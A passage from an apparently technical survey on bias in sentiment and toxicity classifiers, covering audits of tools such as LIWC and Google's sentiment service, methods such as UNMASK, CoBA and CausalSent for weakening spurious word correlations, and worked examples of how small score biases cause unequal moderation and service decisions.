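LIWC was the only one of the six tools to score queer identities lower overall, although none of the identity terms had a negative value in its dictionary. This is probably because LIWC uses the proportion of emotional words in a text. "This man feels happy" has one positive word in four, or 25%. "This bisexual transgender man feels happy" has one in six, or 17%. Writers usually mention sexuality only when it isn't the assumed norm, so sentences about minorities tend to be longer.

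Sentence length accounted for about 22% of the variation in LIWC's scores. Longer sentences should also dilute the unpleasant words in sad sentences and so raise their scores, so some other part of LIWC's formula probably contributes to the overall drop. The result matters beyond sexuality because it shows that a tool can give a minority lower scores without containing any prejudiced entries, in which case deleting identity terms from its dictionary would not change the scores.

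### Names from different countries in real tweets

Names can indicate nationality without making a sentence much longer. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) replaced the people's names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from other countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. They tested four widely used classifiers from Cardiff NLP. The sentiment column shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". The other columns show the percentage change in how many tweets got each label. All changes are relative to the original tweets.

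| Names from | Sentiment | "Anger" | "Hate speech" | "Offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.35 | +4.0% | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| United Kingdom | −1.43 | +2.7% | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| France | −1.58 | −2.5% | +10.5% | +0.1% |
| Spain | −2.46 | −0.4% | +6.0% | +2.7% |
| India | −2.70 | +8.7% | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| Morocco | −2.04 | +60.3% | +2.0% | −4.9% |

Every set of names lowered the sentiment score, including British and American ones. Barriere and Cifuentes think this is because a random name fits a tweet less well than the original. The comparison between countries is therefore more informative than the drop itself, and Indian names scored 1.3 points below British ones. The gap is small, but it would affect every tweet that mentions an Indian name.

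The researchers describe a disadvantage for names from "less Westernized nations". For sentiment, language seems to explain their figures better, since Spanish and Portuguese names did worse than Moroccan ones, and names from the five English-speaking countries did at least as well as French ones.

The classifiers for hate speech and offensive language reversed the order. Names from English-speaking countries increased the hate-speech labels most, and Moroccan names increased them least. The classifier would therefore be somewhat less likely to detect abuse in a tweet that insults a person by name if the name is Moroccan. The percentages look large partly because hate speech was rare. A 23.5% rise in that label came with a fall of only 0.2% in the other label, which implies that about 1% of the tweets were originally labelled as hate speech.

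The 60% rise in anger labels for Moroccan names is hard to interpret. The next highest rise in the results is 8.7%, for India. A few unusual names on the list could explain the Moroccan figure, and separate results for each name would show whether they do.

### Unfamiliar names and unfamiliar languages

Barriere and Cifuentes also tested whether names get lower scores because they are unfamiliar to the pretrained network. For each word w in a tweet, they hid the word and recorded the probability P that the network gave it, based on the rest of the text. Their measure of surprise is the sum over all the words:

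surprise = −ln P(w₁) − ln P(w₂) − … − ln P(wₙ)

A name with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2. Among versions of the same tweet, those with more surprising names tended to get less positive scores. The correlation was −0.14, so familiarity explains only about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for British names (−0.18) than for Moroccan ones (−0.08), so familiarity affects scores among English names at least as much as it disadvantages foreign ones.

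Unfamiliar languages had a clearer effect. The researchers machine-translated the tweets into Basque and Maori, which they assumed the network didn't know. The more surprising a translated tweet was, the more likely the classifier was to label it negative, with correlations of 0.25 for Basque and 0.35 for Maori. Negative labels mostly replaced neutral ones, whose correlations with surprise were −0.20 and −0.36, while positive labels barely changed. The classifier apparently tends to label unfamiliar text negative.

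### Tests in Bengali, German and Japanese

*The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024) tested Bengali sentiment tools on sentences that either stated a Bangladeshi or Indian identity or only implied it. For both nationalities, the tools gave significantly lower scores to sentences that stated the identity than to those that implied it. But the two sets contained unrelated sentences, not counterfactual pairs, so something other than the stated nationality could have caused the difference.

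Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested German and Japanese classifiers with pairs of sentences that differed in more than ethnicity. In German, they compared "the conversation with him" with "the conversation with the Turk". They left the majority group unnamed because people seldom mention it in ordinary speech. That makes the sentences more natural, but a classifier might react to the change from pronoun to noun as well as to the nationality. Adding "the conversation with the Swede" would help to separate the two effects.

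The classifiers also made different kinds of errors. When a sentence mentioned a minority, the Japanese word-count classifier often changed a neutral rating to the lowest one. The pretrained Japanese network made many smaller changes, which still lowered the average rating for minorities. The researchers marked a difference in averages of 3% of the range, or 0.12 points on their scale from 1 to 5. The same difference could result from 12 sentences in 100 losing one point or from 3 in 100 falling from the highest rating to the lowest. A user would probably notice the larger errors sooner.

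Gender differences often ran against men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that classifiers may associate men with violence and aggression.

In the later study on multilingual networks, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found racial bias much more often than gender bias. They trained each classifier five times from different random starting points. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary reviews, but their bias varied substantially. An audit of one copy may therefore be a poor guide to the bias of another copy trained on the same data. The researchers combined the five by majority vote, which makes the results steadier but may hide how biased the worst copy is.

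### How well classifiers read different writers

None of these tests measures how accurately a classifier classifies text written by members of a group. Measuring that requires texts by many writers, a correct label for each text and some information about who wrote it. *‘Slightly disappointing’ vs. ‘worst sh** ever’* (*Journal of Computational Social Science*, 2025) used Google Maps reviews by members of eight ethnic groups, with star ratings as labels. It counted one star as negative, two to four as neutral and five as positive.

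The groups' language differed most in one-star reviews, and classifiers that took no account of ethnicity had trouble with those. The paper's title suggests that some writers express strong dissatisfaction mildly and others bluntly. A classifier can misclassify these reviews without having learned a false polarity for any identity term, because the reviews need not mention ethnicity.

Uneven training data could produce this error. Suppose group A writes "slightly disappointing" in neutral, three-star reviews, and group B writes it equally often in one-star reviews. If the training data has nine reviews from group A for every one from group B, 90% of the phrase's appearances are in neutral reviews. The classifier learns to label the phrase neutral and misses group B's complaints. A business that relied on the scores would overestimate how satisfied group B is.

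The study's remedy is to train the classifier on balanced data and then fine-tune it to take ethnicity into account. In the example, equal numbers from the two groups would reduce the phrase's neutral share from 90% to 50%. The classifier would no longer favour group A's usage, but it still couldn't infer the writer's rating from the phrase. The second step makes sense because information about the writer would resolve this. The study reports that the method reduced bias and improved overall accuracy. However, someone has to know or guess the writers' ethnicity, and a wrong guess could lead the classifier to apply the wrong group's standard.

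Accuracy also depends on the language of the text. *Do language families matter?* (2026) tested five general language models on sentiment in 36 languages. The average F1 was 69.2 out of 100 for negative texts, 62.8 for positive ones and 54.5 for neutral ones. Among language families, the models scored highest on neutral texts in Indo-European languages (60.3) and lowest in an English-based creole (39.4). But on negative texts, they scored highest in the creole (82.6).

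The study's figures show that neutral texts were the hardest in four of the six language families, although the study states that they were hardest in all six. In the other two, Turkic and Austronesian, positive texts had the lowest scores. Those two families and the creole were each represented by one language, so their results may reflect a particular test set as much as the language.

The audits mention several differences within one language that could cause errors, though these are harder to measure. The older bloggers used "Go gray!" to encourage people to stop dyeing their hair, but a classifier trained mainly on younger people's tweets may score "gray" as negative. Venkit and Wilson note that autistic people may express emotion differently in writing, so a classifier might misjudge their mood. Neither audit measured how often such errors occur.

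### What stays the same from one group to another

Audits of the same tool for different groups can give opposite results. In 2021, Google's service gave lower scores to neutral sentences with clinical names for disabilities. In the 2023 audit, it gave slightly higher scores to sentences about queer people. VADER lowered the scores for disability terms but left most terms for sexuality unchanged. A tool that passes a test for one group may therefore fail a test for another. Companies can also change online services at any time, so old results may not describe the current version.

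Results were most consistent for disability, where all four sentiment tools scored at least some terms lower. These terms are also the most likely to contain an unpleasant word or be used as one. For age, the tools usually favoured "young", but only some showed a clear difference. For sexuality and gender, the direction of the difference depended on the tool and sometimes on which of two near-synonyms was used.

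Rare words are a more general weakness. Google and Amazon seem to have protected common identity terms but missed uncommon ones. The Cardiff sentiment classifier gave slightly less positive scores for names to which its network assigned a low probability. A tester who checks only "gay", "Muslim" and a few well-known names could miss the terms most likely to cause errors.

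## Finding and weakening unwanted correlations

Some methods search the training data for words like "Spielberg" that a classifier may wrongly link to positive or negative sentiment, to show developers which links to correct. Others change the training so that false links have less influence, in some cases without anyone having to identify them first.

### Finding the words by matching sentences

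Wang and Culotta start with the words that an ordinary classifier weights most heavily, 366 for film reviews and 270 for Kindle reviews. For each sentence containing one of these words, they find the most similar sentence in the collection that lacks it. They compare only the five words on either side, using BERT's vectors to measure similarity.

In one pair, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. In another, a sentence about the direction of Spielberg matches one about the direction of somebody called Kevin, and both are positive. If a positive label counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, a word's estimated effect is

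effect = average of (label of the sentence with the word − label of its match)

The first pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2 to the effect of "refreshing", and the second contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the effect of "Spielberg".

This works only if the matches are good. The director's name appears in 20 positive reviews and 5 negative ones. If the matches are so poor that their labels are random, those labels average 0, and the name's estimated effect is (20 − 5) / 25 = 0.6, the same as the original skew. Wang and Culotta saw this problem in their data, where some genuine and spurious words had very similar estimated effects, but the genuine words tended to have closer matches.

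They therefore train a second classifier, which labels words instead of sentences, on the words that their annotators had labelled genuine or spurious. Its features include the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and the word's original weight. In the version for film reviews, the average similarity of the matches got a larger weight (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8).

The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The word classifier scored 0.78 on film reviews, 0.66 on Kindle reviews, and 0.82 and 0.69 on two collections of toxic comments. At 0.66, it ranks about one in three of these pairs in the wrong order, so a person should check its list before deleting anything.

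Words labelled for one kind of text can be reused for another. A classifier trained on words from film reviews reached an AUC of 0.70 on Kindle reviews, slightly better than the one trained on Kindle words. The classifier trained on Kindle words reached 0.74 on film reviews, but it ranked "intelligent" among the five most suspicious words, even though the word is usually praise in film reviews.

### What deleting the words costs

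Wang and Culotta then deleted words from the sentiment classifier's vocabulary, starting with the most suspicious. They tested it on sentences where the false link misleads the classifier, such as a negative sentence about Spielberg, and on sentences where the link helps. The sentiment classifier's AUC on the first group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews, but on the second group it fell by about 20 points in both collections.

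The overall result depends on how common each group is. Suppose for simplicity that deletion adds 20 points of accuracy where the links mislead and costs 20 where they help. If the links help in 80% of the affected texts, as the director's name does, the average change is

(0.2 × 20) − (0.8 × 20) = −12 points

On a forum where the shares are reversed, the same deletion raises the score by 12 points. Wang and Culotta's overall score fell as they deleted more words, because their test data contained more sentences where the links helped. A developer who looked only at that score would put the words back.

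A simpler remedy is to keep only words from a published list of opinion words. This was 0.05 to 0.2 worse than using the word classifier, partly because such a list lacks words like "typo".

### How UNMASK searches for patterns

Deleting words can't deal with patterns such as a group of related terms or the length of a text. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, uses language models to propose such patterns and then tests whether a classifier relies on them. It has five steps:

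1. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the programs.
2. The system looks for patterns with a statistical link to a label in 70% of a sample of 5,000 texts, then checks that the link also appears in the other 30%. It allows for the large number of tests and keeps up to ten patterns.
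3. It checks whether the classifier favours the linked label even in texts where that label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if this lowers the probability of the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.
5. The system divides the training texts by label and by whether they contain the pattern. It draws equal numbers from each group and retrains only the network's final layer on them.

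The last step removes the skew. Suppose a religion appears in 700 harmless comments and 300 toxic ones, while 9,200 harmless comments and 800 toxic ones don't mention it. Drawing 300 comments from each of these four groups makes mentions of the religion equally common in harmless and toxic comments. The earlier layers stay unchanged, so the network still represents the religion but is less likely to use it to predict toxicity.

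The fourth step checks which links in the data the classifier uses. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six. The pattern most strongly linked to a label affected neither network enough to pass, so fixing patterns in order of statistical strength would have meant starting with one that neither relied on.

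### Why UNMASK found nothing in the film reviews

For sentiment, the system found ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns appeared in enough texts to be tested, and BERT relied on none of these. Removing a pattern changed the probability by an average of 0.26 percentage points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDB.

The patterns were groups of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". The rewriting has to keep the correct label, so "a superb film" might become "a magnificent film", which BERT should still classify as positive. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on one set of opinion words when others express the same opinion. It doesn't show that BERT ignores opinion words, although *UNMASK* describes these links as ones the models "have learned to ignore".

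We also can't conclude anything about "Spielberg", "Mexican" or "Monday" from this result, because none of the patterns tested was a name, a nationality or a day. GPT-4o may never have proposed such words. "Spielberg" appears in 25 of 2,000 reviews, or about one review in every two batches of 40, so GPT-4o would have little reason to notice it. The experiment also used only one network, trained once.

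The study tried correcting BERT for the opinion words anyway. Reweighting the IMDB data hardly changed accuracy on IMDB reviews (92.1% to 91.9%) but lowered it on tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%. A more drastic method, erasing the patterns' directions from the network's internal vectors, cut IMDB accuracy to 72.2%, which is roughly what one would expect from removing information about the opinion itself.

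### Better results on toxic comments

In a collection of toxic and harmless comments, six of the ten patterns contained identity terms for race, religion or sexual orientation, and BERT relied on all ten. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed.

The study divided the test comments into 16 groups, by label and by which of eight identities they mentioned. After reweighting, BERT's accuracy on the group where it did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% on the worst group using identity labels assigned by people, so the automatic patterns were an adequate substitute here.

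A simpler search for the ten single words most strongly linked to a label found only insults and no identity terms. UNMASK's advantage may therefore come from using a language model to group many rare terms into one pattern. UNMASK still missed "male" and "female", two of the eight identities.

Another of the ten patterns was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Wang and Culotta's method ranks both words among the most genuine signs of toxicity. Treating them as a fault to be corrected also seems odd when UNMASK's own account of the film reviews treats opinion words as legitimate evidence. The statistical tests and edits can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether it should rely on that pattern.

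Reducing reliance on identity terms can also make abuse harder to detect. With a different training method, UNMASK's patterns led to higher accuracy than the single insults on harmless comments but lower accuracy on toxic ones, for each of the eight identities.

### Adding reviews with the opposite opinion

A developer can also add new texts instead of discarding or reweighting existing ones. Jin and colleagues trace this approach to Kaushik and colleagues, who in 2020 had people edit texts as little as possible to reverse their labels. An editor might change "Spielberg's new film is gripping" to "Spielberg's new film is dull". With both versions in the training data, the name appears once under each label.

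If an editor does this for all 25 reviews that contain the director's name, the 20 positive reviews produce 20 negative copies and the 5 negative reviews produce 5 positive copies. The name then appears 25 times under each label, and its naive Bayes weight falls from 1.39 to ln(25 / 25) = 0.

The same procedure can strengthen the weight of a real opinion word. "Dull" appeared in 10 positive reviews, perhaps in phrases like "never dull", and 30 negative ones. If the editors replace "dull" when they reverse the 30 negative reviews but keep it when they reverse the 10 positive ones, the counts become 10 positive and 40 negative, and the word's weight goes from −1.10 to −1.39. Unlike deletion, this method can weaken a false link without removing useful evidence.

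Jin and colleagues report that adding the human-edited reviews raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews from 91.5% to 93.2%. They object that such small edits produce texts too similar to the originals, and a network can overfit to them. *UNMASK* also cites Joshi and He (2022), who found that the benefit depends on which kinds of edits people make. The edits can also introduce new skews. If editors keep choosing "dull" and "gripping", a network may rely too heavily on those two words. *UNMASK* kept its rewritten texts out of training for this reason.

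### Automatic rewriting with CoBA

In CoBA, a method by Jin and colleagues, a language model makes larger changes. It first breaks a review into statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).

Several classifiers then estimate which words most affected their answers. A word counts as real evidence if it mattered to most of the classifiers, and as spurious if it mattered only to a minority. The language model reverses the opinion in statements with real evidence and leaves those with spurious words unchanged. The program then shuffles some of the remaining statements and drops a few, and the language model writes a new review from the result. It also swaps gendered words, so that a false link between gender and the label is less likely to remain.

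With these reviews added, BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews was 95.4%. AugGPT, which adds varied reviews without targeting false links, reached 92.2%, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from more data.

The larger gain was on the human-edited reviews. BERT trained without added data classified 52.3% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. CoBA raised this to 87.2%, and an earlier automatic method, AutoCAD, reached 86.1%. However, both methods train BERT on reviews with a reversed opinion, and the test uses the same kind of review, so the gain may be smaller for false links that appear in other forms.

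The voting rule can also fail because all the classifiers learn from the same reviews. If most of them pick up the false link between "Spielberg" and praise, his name will count as real evidence. A developer can add known spurious words by hand, but has to find them first. The new reviews are all positive or negative, so the network can't learn from them what a neutral text looks like.

### Penalties for unequal scores

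A developer can also leave the training texts alone and change what training rewards. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, describe how Garg and colleagues did this for a toxicity classifier. They swapped the identity term in a comment and penalised any difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions. In general form, training minimises

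classification error + λ × |f(x) − f(x′)|

where x and x′ are the two versions, f is the classifier's output and λ is a number the developer chooses. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ makes unequal outputs more costly, but if it is too large, training can reduce the total by giving every text nearly the same score.

The penalty depends only on the difference between the versions' scores. If "The company is Mexican" scores 0.30 and "The company is Italian" scores 0.70, training could move both scores to 0.50 or both to 0.30. Both results satisfy the penalty, but the second labels two neutral sentences as negative. Adding neutral examples to the training data would make the first result more likely.

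As in testing, the swaps must leave the correct label unchanged. Demir and colleagues report that Veitch and colleagues found that the right penalty depends on whether the text determines the label or the label shapes the text. An annotator who reads a review and labels it is an example of the first, while a customer who chooses a star rating and then writes a review to justify it is closer to the second.

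### Limiting a word to its estimated effect

A penalty that pushes the difference to zero suits "Mexican" but not "love", which often does express an opinion. *CausalSent*, the method of Frees and Pollack, instead pushes the difference towards an estimate of the word's own effect:

penalty = average of (f(text with the word) − f(text without it) − estimated effect)²

When the estimated effect is 0, this penalty is a squared version of the pairwise penalty. For "love" in film reviews, the estimated effect is 0.029, so the penalty allows the word to raise the probability of a positive label by 2.9 percentage points.

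The estimate has two parts. The first is the average difference between the classifier's outputs with and without the word. The second corrects for the classifier's mistakes:

correction = average of (weight × (correct label − f(text)))

A second output of the network learns the weights, which have an effect similar to giving more influence to reviews that contain the word in an unlikely context. For example, "love" in a review of a war film counts for more than "love" in a review of a romance. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification error, the error in the learned weights, the penalty above and a term that discourages large numbers in the network.

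In Frees and Pollack's tests with an artificial word, estimates of the word's effect depended heavily on the model's design. With a simple final layer for sentiment, the average estimate was −0.47, close to the true effect of −0.50. With a more complex final layer, it was −0.07. Letting the pretrained network adapt during training made some estimates larger than 1, which is impossible for a change in probability.

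Those two choices also gave the best sentiment classification, with an accuracy of 87.4%. The best-scoring classifier and the one that estimated effects well were therefore different versions, so the 87.4% doesn't show how much accuracy is lost with accurate regularisation.

The penalty may also have been too weak to matter. If "love" raised the probability by its full correlation of 18.4 points, the squared distance from 2.9 points would be 0.155², or 0.024. The largest weight Frees and Pollack tried in their study of "love" was 0.1, so the penalty would add only 0.0024 to the total.

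Frees and Pollack didn't test whether their penalty helps on texts where "love" suggests the wrong label. They cite Bansal and Sharma (2023), whose related method performed about as well as others overall but was up to 10% more accurate within groups of texts defined by the word and the label. That method relied mainly on adding artificial examples to the training data and less on the penalty, so its results support estimating a word's effect more than this particular penalty.

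### Training a network to forget the topic

Some of these methods require a list of words, which may not exist for a new subject. During the COVID-19 pandemic, words such as "hydroxychloroquine" and "mandate" suddenly became common in angry posts. In *Neural Contrastive Clustering*, Mowery (2022) assumed that words tied to a topic rarely express emotion themselves, and trained a network to recognise anger while making the topic harder to recognise.

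A program first sorted Reddit sentences into 50 topics without human labels. The network has a shared part, based on RoBERTa, and two outputs. One output predicts anger, and the other predicts whether the sentence has a recognisable topic. The sentences with a topic come mostly from subjects that often appear in angry posts. Training alternates between three steps. The first improves the shared part and the anger output, and the second improves only the topic output. The third uses reversed topic labels to change only the shared part, so that this part supplies less information about the topic.

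Mowery's data also included sentences that a biased reader might wrongly call angry. The ordinary network classified 33% of these correctly, and the new one 67%. Mowery also tried replacing 1,029 hand-picked topic words with "it" in the ordinary network's input, but this raised its accuracy on these sentences only to 42%. A word list can't cover every phrase that hints at a controversial topic, which may be why the new network did better. F1 on all test sentences fell only from 0.61 to 0.59 with the new training, and in a slightly larger network it rose from 0.60 to 0.63.

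None of the difficult sentences was actually angry, so a network could improve on them just by predicting anger less often. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because F1 barely changed. The number of difficult sentences tested is unclear. The results table gives 263, but that is the number in the whole collection, and a random test set of one fifth would contain about 53. If only 53 were tested, each sentence would account for almost 2 percentage points.

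The assumption behind the method also fails for some subjects. Mowery notes that references to death usually go with violent topics and negative sentiment, but may be praise in a discussion of murder mysteries. A network trained to discard topic information would have trouble distinguishing these uses.

### Naming the false link during training

A developer who knows about a false link can also describe it to the model during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with Llama 3 8B, a general language model, on restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that every review mentioning the ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. In the test reviews, the link was reversed.

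In ordinary training, the model learned to rely on mentions of ambiance, and its accuracy fell. The researchers instead tried adding an instruction to every training example, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," and leaving it out when they tested the model. The best of six instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy.

A plausible explanation for why asking for the error helps prevent it is that the instruction already accounts for the pattern in the training scores. The model can fit those scores by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to treat ambiance as a good sign in general. The other results fit this explanation. Instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse than those about ambiance. The more strongly an instruction made the untrained model favour ambiance, the better it tended to work in training,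 with a correlation of 0.90.

Adding the warning "All reviews have a sentiment of 0-4 inclusive, regardless of category" at test time made little difference to a model trained in the ordinary way. In the researchers' experiments on data without the unwanted pattern, the training instruction did not significantly reduce performance.

The experiment used an unusually easy case, because the link was perfect and each review came with a tag naming the subjects it mentioned. The method still did better in a second test, which used food as the false cue and had no tags. The skew around a director's name is much weaker, and a model might find it hard to use an instruction that lists hundreds of names. The method can also backfire. When the researchers told the trained model to score ambiance reviews higher, it relied on the link more than a model trained without the instruction.

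### Alignment training can widen differences between groups

General language models usually go through alignment training, which teaches them to write answers people prefer. A separate reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In October 2026, Demir and colleagues reported that this training can increase differences between demographic groups.

Researchers built pairs of requests that differed only in whether the person was Black or white, or female or male, choosing requests where the group shouldn't affect the answer. The initial model had learned from 10,000 requests that mentioned no demographic group. It treated the groups fairly equally but wasn't very helpful. Standard alignment training made it more helpful but also increased the differences between groups in its answers and its yes-or-no decisions about people.

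The reward model was part of the cause. When the researchers changed only the group named in the request and kept the answer identical, the reward model scored the answer higher for the white person in 69% of comparisons and for the man in 74%. A constant preference would cancel out in training, because training only compares answers to the same request. But the reward model also scored answers slightly higher when they were written for the group named in the request, so training rewarded the model for writing different answers to different groups.

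For their best remedy, the researchers change the demographic words in an answer written for one group and score it alongside the answers written for the other group. Training then reduces the gap between the average scores. This kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of the differences, but none of the methods they tried stopped the differences from growing.

These results concern generated answers and decisions, not sentiment labels, and come from one model with 4 billion parameters. Still, developers who use a general model as a sentiment classifier can't assume that alignment training has removed its false links. Another of the remedies did well on tests with fixed answers but left clear differences in free text. A model could also write even-handed advice but assign skewed sentiment labels, so developers should test the labels too.

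### What each method requires and costs

The table compares the methods with measured results. The improvements come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What the developer must know or supply | Improvement where false links mislead | Effect on other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words (Wang and Culotta) | 200 to 300 words labelled genuine or spurious | Up to 20 to 30 points of AUC | About 20 points of AUC lost where the links helped |
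| *UNMASK*, on toxic comments | No word list, but two general language models | 12.9 points of worst-group accuracy | 1.6 points of average accuracy lost |
| CoBA (Jin and colleagues) | No word list, but several trained classifiers and a language model | 34.9 points on human-edited reviews | 3.9 points gained on ordinary reviews |
| Forgetting the topic (Mowery) | No word list, but topics that a program can find | 34 points on difficult sentences | F1 down 0.02 |
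| Naming the link (Wichers and colleagues) | A description of the false link | Most of the lost accuracy recovered | No significant loss on data without the unwanted pattern |

The pairwise penalty also requires a list of terms to swap, and *CausalSent* requires a chosen word and a reliable estimate of its effect. Adjusted word vectors can be built once and used in many classifiers, but those classifiers can relearn the same association from labelled data.

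For a short list of known identity terms, swapping the terms or penalising unequal scores is the most direct approach, since the developer can test exactly those terms afterwards. It won't help with names missing from the list. Methods that need no list rely on assumptions that are harder to check. UNMASK works only if a language model detects the pattern, and CoBA could treat an error shared by most of its classifiers as real evidence.

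A small loss of accuracy isn't necessarily a reason to reject a remedy, since false links often improve accuracy on a test set. A gain, as with CoBA, suggests that the classifier also learned something else, perhaps from more varied examples. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for texts where the false link helps and texts where it causes errors.

Tests of a corrected classifier should also include neutral sentences. Mowery's difficult sentences come closest to such a test, but none of the sentiment experiments measured whether the corrected classifier would label "The company is Mexican" neutral. A classifier could do much better on negative reviews of Spielberg's films and still give a positive label to a sentence that only says he directed one.

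## Harm when biased scores are used in practice

In July 2016, Google released a public test version of its Cloud Natural Language service, which companies can connect to their own software to analyse text. It can score a text's sentiment from −1 to 1. In October 2017, a reporter at the technology site Motherboard tested it on short statements of identity. *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reports that the service scored "I'm Christian" as positive and "I'm a Sikh" as even more positive, but "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. Statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman also scored negative, while one about being a dog was neutral.

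### The scores and Google's response

Three other news sites published figures at about the same time: PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017), Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) and Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017).

| Sentence | PinkNews | Engadget | Mashable |
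|---|---|---|---|
| I'm straight | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| I'm homosexual | −0.4 | −0.4 | – |
| I'm a homosexual | – | – | −0.5 |
| I'm gay | – | −0.2 | – |
| I'm queer | – | – | −0.1 |
| I'm black | – | – | −0.1 |
| I'm a jew | – | – | −0.1 |

The sites report different scores for "I'm straight", 0 and 0.1. They may have used different versions of the service, or Google may have changed it between the tests. Either way, "I'm homosexual" scored at least 0.4 lower, a fifth of the scale.

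On October 25, a Google spokesperson apologised and promised to "correct this specific case" and work on improving the models. Google would not tell Motherboard how it had trained the service. The article suggests that "Jew" scored badly because hate sites tend to use that word, while news sites more often write "Jewish". This is plausible, but nobody outside Google could check it.

Shortly after the story appeared, Mashable found that some scores had changed. "I'm black" had risen from −0.1 to 0.0, but "I'm a jew" had fallen from −0.1 to −0.2. By 2023, when Ungless and colleagues tested Google's service, adding "gay" or "straight" to a sentence no longer changed its score, so Google seems to have corrected the best-known case. Meanwhile, Venkit and Wilson had found low scores for clinical names of disabilities, a problem the news stories had not mentioned.

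Mashable also reported a score of 0.0 for "White power". That score is defensible as a measure of sentiment because the slogan contains no opinion word. But a website that used the scores to find hostile posts would have treated the slogan as more acceptable than "I'm a jew".

### Why a small bias does not average out

Most measured biases are much smaller than 0.4. In the 2018 contest, the average differences reached roughly 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier scores every text about a certain group too low by that amount, and each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The bias would then be hardly noticeable in a single text.

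Averaging many texts reduces the random error but not the bias. The standard error of an average, which is the typical size of its remaining random error, is

standard error = 0.2 / √n

where n is the number of texts.

| Texts averaged | Standard error | Bias | Bias divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 15 |

With 10,000 texts, the bias is 15 times the standard error. An analyst who compared this average with that of an unaffected group would find a highly statistically significant difference even if the writers felt the same about both groups. A larger sample would make the false result look more certain.

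The bias shifts the overall average less if few of the texts mention the group. If one text in ten does, the average shifts by only 0.003, or 1.5 standard errors. A company that tracks one average for all its customers may never notice the problem, while one that compares groups will report a difference that doesn't exist.

### How a cut-off turns a score into a decision

Suppose a website automatically removes every post that scores below a cut-off. Neutral posts should score 0.50, but random error pushes some below the cut-off. If the classifier has a bias of −0.03 against posts that mention a certain group, the scores of neutral posts that mention the group centre on 0.47 instead. The table assumes that the random errors follow a bell curve.

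| Cut-off | Removed per 10,000 neutral posts, no bias | Removed per 10,000 neutral posts, with bias | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 5,596 | 12% |
| 0.30 | 1,587 | 1,977 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 228 | 322 | 41% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.10 protects most neutral posts, including most of those about the group. But it also makes removal rates more unequal in relative terms, because a small shift has a proportionally larger effect at the edge of a bell curve. A website could truthfully say that it wrongly removes only about 3% of neutral posts about the group and still remove them 41% more often than other neutral posts.

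In a complaints queue, a falsely positive score can harm customers by lowering their priority. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints from each of two towns, and its staff can phone only the 400 customers with the lowest scores. Customers in both towns are equally unhappy, and without bias their scores would average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each town would then get about 200 calls. If the classifier adds 0.03 whenever a message names the second town, perhaps because travel reviewers praise it, the first town gets about 221 calls and the second about 179.

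The 21 customers who lose a call all have scores near the cut-off. A customer in either town who sends a furious message that scores 0.05 still gets a call. A manager who tests the system by checking a few extreme messages by hand would therefore miss the error.

### Which harms have evidence behind them

A biased score can lead to worse treatment, such as slower service, a removed post or a lower place in a ranking. It can also harm people by portraying them negatively. A gay user who sees a score of −0.4 next to "I'm homosexual" has reason to feel insulted even if nobody acts on the number.

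The evidence that biased scores harm people is more direct for portrayal than for worse treatment, because a biased score is itself a harmful portrayal. Researchers have usually documented biased scores without showing that they led to decisions that treated people worse.

| Possible harm | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning score | Google's 2017 scores and its apology | How many users saw such scores |
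| Lower ranking | Lower scores for Mexican restaurants in Speer's earlier work | That restaurants lost customers |
| Removed posts | Higher toxicity scores for harmless comments that name a group | That a particular website removed them |
| Slower service | Classifiers that misread complaints in tests | That a customer waited longer |
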